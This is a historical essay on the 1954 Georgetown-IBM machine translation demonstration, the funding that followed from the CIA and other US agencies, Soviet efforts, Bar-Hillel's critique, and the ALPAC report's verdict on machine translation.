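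Ornstein corrected the press coverage most clearly, in Science in October 1955. He wrote that enthusiastic reports had led people to think automatic translation was mostly solved, when much work remained. He called the time when a machine could take in a Russian scientific book and produce an acceptable translation "still distant". Twenty months earlier, Sheridan had estimated three to five years. Ornstein said that Dostert kept repeating the Kitty Hawk comparison to restrain the more glowing descriptions. But Ornstein himself repeated the estimate of 100 rules for 20,000 words without questioning it.

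According to Hutchins, other machine translation researchers objected that Dostert and IBM had announced their research through the newspapers, had shown a system that was not even a prototype, and had passed off as translations sentences that the computer must have stored whole. Sheridan's program did more than retrieve stored sentences, but the critics had no way to find that out, which made their complaint about the newspapers a serious one. Many of them first learned from the press that Georgetown was working on machine translation. Sheridan and Dostert gave talks later in 1954, but Sheridan's written account appeared only in 1955, and Garvin did not publish his sentences and dictionary entries until 1967.

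Leonard Brandwood, who worked with Andrew Booth in London, complained in 1956 that he could not tell how the system worked. In *The History and Recent Progress of Machine Translation*, Booth called the experiment "spectacularly publicized" and apparently "an isolated demonstration", since the group had not been actively publishing. At MIT, William Locke and Victor Yngve decided that researchers could no longer rely on personal contacts to know what others were doing, so they founded the journal *Mechanical Translation*, whose first issue came out in March 1954.

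### Dostert's claims of 1955

Dostert published his own assessment a year after the demonstration, in a chapter of a book that Locke and Booth edited. He was less cautious there than "Kitty Hawk" would suggest. In the passages that Hutchins quotes, he wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and that "the necessity of pre- and post-editing has not been verified". He also said it had shown that the main problem was linguistic analysis and had laid the basis for a broader system of dictionary codes.

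Dostert restated the six rules as general symbolic operations. Reversing two words became "AB > BA", for example, and other symbols stood for omitting or inserting a word. He did not illustrate the rules with sentences from the experiment or mention that the dictionary split some words into stems and endings. Hutchins thinks he was trying to give the rules some kind of universal status. Dostert also discussed a "core syntax" common to several languages, which an experiment with one pair of languages could not test.

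The claim about editing was the most important, because a machine that needs no editor saves far more labour than one that does. Taken literally, Dostert said only that nobody had shown editing to be necessary. The demonstration could not have shown that it was necessary, even if it was, because Garvin had chosen sentences that suited the rules, without negatives or subordinate clauses, which had the same effect as pre-editing. He had also fitted some dictionary entries to the English he wanted, so he had done part of a post-editor's work before the computer ran.

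The designers picked the sentences themselves, and many were variants of one another, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the program would fail on other Russian text. Even if it had correctly translated sixty sentences drawn at random from Soviet journals, its true failure rate could still have been about 5 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Dostert needed to run the program on Russian that somebody else had chosen and count how often a person had to correct the English. He acknowledged in the same chapter that the output might need "certain stylistic revisions", as human translations do, but he did not say how an editor could tell a stylistic flaw from a mistranslation without reading the Russian.

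## Who paid, and what had been delivered by 1966

Dostert also hoped the demonstration would bring in money. Hutchins thinks this was probably Dostert's more important aim, and that he achieved it. Hutchins writes that the "immediate result" was CIA funding for research at Georgetown, about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. Government records roughly support the amounts, but the first grant came almost two and a half years after the demonstration.

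### What the agencies spent

In 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics published figures from the five agencies paying for machine translation research. ALPAC made its own count for the National Academy of Sciences, covering the years up to 1965.

| Agency | Before 1960 | 1960 | 1961 (planned) | ALPAC's total to 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $3,400,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,500,000 | $9,613,000 |
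| National Science Foundation | $1,063,300 | $325,000 | $490,000 | $6,585,227 |
| CIA | $315,000 | $177,000 | $922,000 | $1,314,869 |
| Army | $109,000 | $170,000 | $225,000 | $1,322,000 |
| Navy | $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $971,600 |
| Total | $4,937,300 | $2,122,000 | $3,207,000 | $19,806,696 |

The totals depend on what each agency counted. The House table lists only $50,000 for the Navy before 1960, but a longer list of Navy contracts in the same report comes to $416,600 because it includes work on computer memories and on machines for reading print.

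According to the House committee's figures, the Air Force spent more up to 1960 than the other four agencies combined, and its largest contracts went to IBM. Two of them, worth $1.77 million, funded work on a translating machine built around a glass disk that Gilbert King had invented. The disk was ten inches across and stored a Russian-English dictionary of 550,000 words. Georgetown had received much less by 1960, a total of $730,000. The CIA provided $503,400 of this, the Department of Defense $120,000 and the National Science Foundation $106,600.

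### How Georgetown got its grant

The Foundation made its first grant to Georgetown, for $100,000, on 29 June 1956. The CIA supplied $65,000 of it. Two more yearly grants followed, and over the three years the CIA provided $305,000 of the total of about $411,000. (A note in ALPAC's report gives the CIA's share as $205,000, but the figures in the report's table add up to $305,000.) These grants are presumably the first $400,000 in Hutchins's account, although a quarter of the money was the Foundation's own.

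By March 1963 the CIA had also paid Georgetown $1.31 million directly. The Foundation's grants bring the total to about $1.73 million, slightly less than the sum of Hutchins's figures and less than a tenth of all the funding ALPAC counted. The CIA made more than $1.1 million of its direct grants after the House hearings of May 1960, which is why the committee's figure for Georgetown is so much lower than the later ones.

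The CIA explained the delay in *Machine Translation* (Borel 1960), a statement that one of its assistant directors prepared for the House committee. In early 1955, after one of a series of proposals from Dostert, the CIA approached the Foundation and asked whether the Department of Defense was interested. The department's representatives answered that they could not authorise funds, but would be very much interested in such a device "once its feasibility has been firmly established". A year earlier, IBM's press release had reported that the people in charge of the experiment considered feasibility "definitely established". The demonstration had evidently not convinced the department, although Duncan Harkin, who worked there, had said at the 1952 MIT conference that he believed the department would fund projects.

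There are other reasons to doubt that the demonstration led the government to fund machine translation. The CIA had been interested since 1951, and Borel does not mention the demonstration in his history of how the agency came to pay for the work. In 1954 the Air Force was already funding Anthony Oettinger's automatic Russian dictionary at Harvard. In June 1953 the Navy gave the International Telemeter Corporation a contract for the optical memory that later became the central part of IBM's translating machine, so the approach that received the most money was under way seven months before the demonstration.

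Hutchins also credits the demonstration with stimulating research at MIT, the University of Washington and elsewhere. This fits the timing of MIT's first Foundation grant, $18,700 in October 1954, but both universities had already been working on machine translation. The demonstration probably helped Dostert in particular, because the CIA also had proposals from MIT and Battelle and chose to support his. But its effect on that decision is hard to separate from the effect of his long friendship with Allen Dulles, the agency's director.

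### The response in Moscow

The demonstration's influence is easier to trace in the Soviet Union. Dimitrij Panov, the director of the Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM's headquarters in early 1954 and apparently saw the program run. In October he surveyed the prospects for computing. According to Hutchins, his survey prompted the KGB to support machine translation at the Institute for Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology, where Panov was by then deputy director. Soviet journals explained Garvin's six rules in 1955, and Panov's institute ran its first trials late that year.

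Its program translated from English into Russian and had a dictionary of 952 English words. Like Garvin's, it chose a translation by checking neighbouring words. For "many", it first checked whether the previous word was "how", then whether it was "as", and so on through a series of yes-or-no tests, each leading to a translation or another test. But it allowed more than two translations for a word, and its dictionary recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective. Hutchins thinks this made it easy to extend to new subjects, unlike Garvin's codes.

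In early 1956, Soviet experts announced in the journal *Problems of Linguistics* that they had started their research from what they had learned about the Georgetown-IBM experiment and had already gone beyond it. Four years later, Dostert told the House committee that 700 to 1,000 Soviet specialists were working on about 50 languages and that the system was operational for some of them. He also proposed a national academy of language sciences with 300 to 500 staff and a budget of about $15 million a year. That was seven times what the five agencies were spending on machine translation, though the academy would also have covered subjects such as language teaching.

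The CIA's witness agreed that the Soviet programme was much larger than the American one, but said a shortage of computer time had limited it. The committee found that Soviet publications mentioned very few experiments on computers, which casts doubt on Dostert's claim of operative systems. The committee nevertheless thought his academy had "considerable merit".

### Georgetown without the 1954 codes

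Georgetown had asked the Foundation for money to extend the results of 1954 to complete texts in organic chemistry. But the researchers abandoned the old coding after examining it for a few months. They disagreed about what should replace it, so Dostert let four methods compete.

Garvin worked on the syntax of Russian sentences. Ariadne Lukjanow added new codes to dictionary entries, and the program compared these codes to work out how words belonged together. Michael Zarechnak analysed sentences at several levels, from word forms to syntax. A. F. R. Brown, who worked alone on French, wrote rules for one sentence, tried them on another, added any missing rules and moved on to the next. Georgetown eventually adopted Zarechnak's analysis and Brown's programming techniques, and Garvin and Lukjanow left to continue their work elsewhere.

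By 1960 the project's Russian dictionary had 10,800 entries, a little over half of the 20,000 words Dostert had spoken of in 1954. The staff had punched 415,000 words of Russian text onto cards. The Foundation described the results as "crude output in English words" in its summary for the House committee, and said that some of the problems of translation had been solved.

The suspicion that had followed the 1954 demonstration also returned in 1961, when Lukjanow's new company showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, England, but refused to try its system on any other Russian text. Hutchins calls this a clear deception, although Georgetown had not sanctioned it.

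### The forecasts fall due

Even Dostert's longer estimate of five years ran out in January 1959. When the House committee reported in June 1960, it found no operational systems. The only optimistic estimate it heard was for some time in 1961.

Hurd's forecast of an IBM machine designed for translation came closest to being right. An experimental model was running by 1960, replacing Russian words with English equivalents at about 30 words a second, and King's group had begun to translate phrase by phrase. Dostert's machine for reading printed Russian was further behind. Baird-Atomic was building one for the Air Force, but the machine read only from photographic film and could not yet handle charts or photographs. Georgetown still relied on people punching cards.

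Yngve (1960) gave the most pessimistic testimony about quality, in *Mechanical Translation Research*. He knew of no existing or proposed system that could, in the next few years, produce adequate translations, by which he meant translations that could compete with a person's. If pressed for a figure, he said, he would put the accuracy then possible at under 50 per cent, but he thought such percentages meant very little because some errors are much more serious than others.

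To show what an error rate of 5 per cent could mean, Yngve described an imaginary post office. It sends every letter addressed to "Washington" to the capital if it was posted east of the Mississippi, and to the state if it was posted further west. Most letters arrive, but the ones for Washington, Georgia, never do. He thought that rules like this for words with several meanings made translations unreliable. Garvin had used the same kind of rule when he gave each Russian case ending a single English preposition.

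Oettinger warned the committee that smooth translations can mislead. If a dictionary has only one English equivalent for each Russian word, he said, the program doesn't have to choose between equivalents and the English reads well. The program will still make mistakes, but a reader will assume that smooth English is right. Many words in the 1954 dictionary had only one equivalent, and reporters who knew no Russian could judge the demonstration only by its English.

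Lack of money does not explain the missed forecasts. Yngve said he knew of nobody with a sensible proposal who had gone long without adequate support, and the House committee also considered the funding sufficient.

In 1955 Dostert had written that the need for editing was unproven, but by 1960 he had changed his position. He told the committee that year that every translation staff he had ever known provided for revision, and he objected to the view that revision made a machine's output trivial. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards doubted that a machine and a post-editor would save any time, because he thought conscientious post-editors would work no faster than translators.

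Dostert also asked the committee for a fairer test than the one he had staged in 1954. Georgetown's program would translate a randomly chosen Russian text, and a qualified chemist would judge the result. The committee included the results in an appendix to its report, but concluded that there were too few data to assess the value of machine translation with post-editing. It recommended that Georgetown begin production on a small scale so that users could comment, and it called continued research "a must".

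### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, who had organised the MIT conference, had meanwhile become the field's best-known critic. The US Office of Naval Research paid for his survey of the American and British projects, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States and Great Britain*, according to the Centre for Computing History's catalogue. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that fully automatic high-quality translation was impossible and that better computers and grammars would not change this.

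His example was a very short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. It includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where a small child plays. English readers unconsciously choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. A translator has to make the same choice if the target language has different words for the two.

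Neither grammar nor a dictionary settles the matter, since both meanings are nouns and "in the pen" is correct English for either. Looking at more of the surrounding words, as Weaver had suggested in 1949, does not help much either, because the story never mentions the size of anything. A machine would need to know how large boxes and pens are and to draw the right conclusion. Bar-Hillel saw that other sentences would depend on other facts, with no end to them, so that the machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia. He dismissed that idea as fantasy and recommended that machines and post-editors work together. (Present-day language models usually get sentences like this right, having learned such facts from large amounts of text.)

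The argument was strong against Dostert's 1955 claim that nobody had shown editing to be necessary. It was much weaker against the CIA, which wanted only a usable product. An analyst who read that a box was inside a writing pen would probably notice the mistake. Plausible mistakes, such as a wrong chemical term, were more dangerous, and Bar-Hillel's example does not show how common those would be in translations of technical Russian.

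The sponsors had different targets. The Army told the House committee that machine translation meant conveying the intended idea correctly in 90 to 95 per cent of sentences, without editing. The Foundation wanted complete automation and did not believe research scientists would find crude, unedited output useful. A system could therefore satisfy the CIA and still fail to meet the standards of the Foundation, which administered its grants.

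### ALPAC's judgement

ALPAC used a strict definition of machine translation that ruled out any human editing. It told the National Academy of Sciences that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and none was in immediate prospect. Its main evidence was that when Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, "after 8 years of work", it needed post-editors. The edited translation took slightly longer than an ordinary human translation and cost more.

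Pierce (1965), by the committee's chairman, presents the Georgetown trial as "the demonstration" that machine translation did not exist. The final report uses the trial only to support the committee's "contention", which is more reasonable for a single case. The figure of eight years is also on the high side, since Georgetown had held a grant for only six of them.

ALPAC had better evidence on how well people could read machine output. The American Institutes for Research tested readers on Russian documents that the Air Force's system had translated, with and without post-editing, and compared them with readers of human translations.

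| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These results are bad for a machine that was supposed to replace translators, but the unedited output might have been good enough for someone deciding whether an article was worth translating properly. Its readers reached more than 70 per cent of the comprehension level of those with a human translation. In the earth sciences, post-editing hardly improved comprehension.

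The Air Force's system was not cheap or quick either. Its post-edited translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. The average document took 109 days to pass through the system because it waited in queues and then for post-editing and production, although the CIA had told Congress that a computer could translate up to 50,000 words an hour. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and guaranteed 100 pages in 30 days.

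ALPAC also thought the service's translations were better. Seven editors ranked ten translations, five from each source, and gave the service 2,350 points and the Air Force 1,500. But the committee calculated that a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance with so few translations.

ALPAC then compared recent machine translations with those from 1954. It printed parts of a Russian article on space biology as translated by four recent systems. One was Georgetown's system, which Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had installed at Ispra in Italy in 1963. The Euratom version is understandable in places, but it leaves many Russian words untranslated and turns guinea pigs ("sea pigs" in Russian) into "the maritime piglets". Underneath, ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the 1954 experiment, such as "They prepare ammonite", and remarked that these earlier samples were more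 readable. It called the early translations "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins objects that ALPAC judged later work against a demonstration built for show. Garvin had designed the 1954 program for a small range of sentences, and Hutchins says ALPAC failed to acknowledge how artificial it was. His objection is only partly fair, because ALPAC described the sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and wrote in a footnote that excellent output from such text had no practical significance. It complained that the early results had misled people.

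Hutchins is right that the comparison hides Georgetown's progress. The 1954 program, with its 250 dictionary entries, could not have translated the biology article. The later system translated an article its designers had not written, and a patient reader could partly follow the result.

Some of the people who built these systems had also lost confidence in them as a business. Garvin, by then at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, told ALPAC that he would not advise his company to set up a translation service. King, who had moved to the Itek Corporation, said Itek would offer one, but with post-editing.

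ALPAC wanted some of the research to continue. It credited work on machine translation with important advances in linguistics, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on using computers to study language. He wanted large projects, because small experiments and "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

For practical translation, the committee preferred simpler help from computers. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they did not know, and a computer printed a list of German equivalents in the order of the text. In the agency's trials, translators without such a list took 66 per cent longer on average, and having one cut errors by a third. Hutchins argues that the 1954 demonstration encouraged researchers to neglect such aids by leading many of them to assume that their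 main goal should be high-quality translation by the machine itself.
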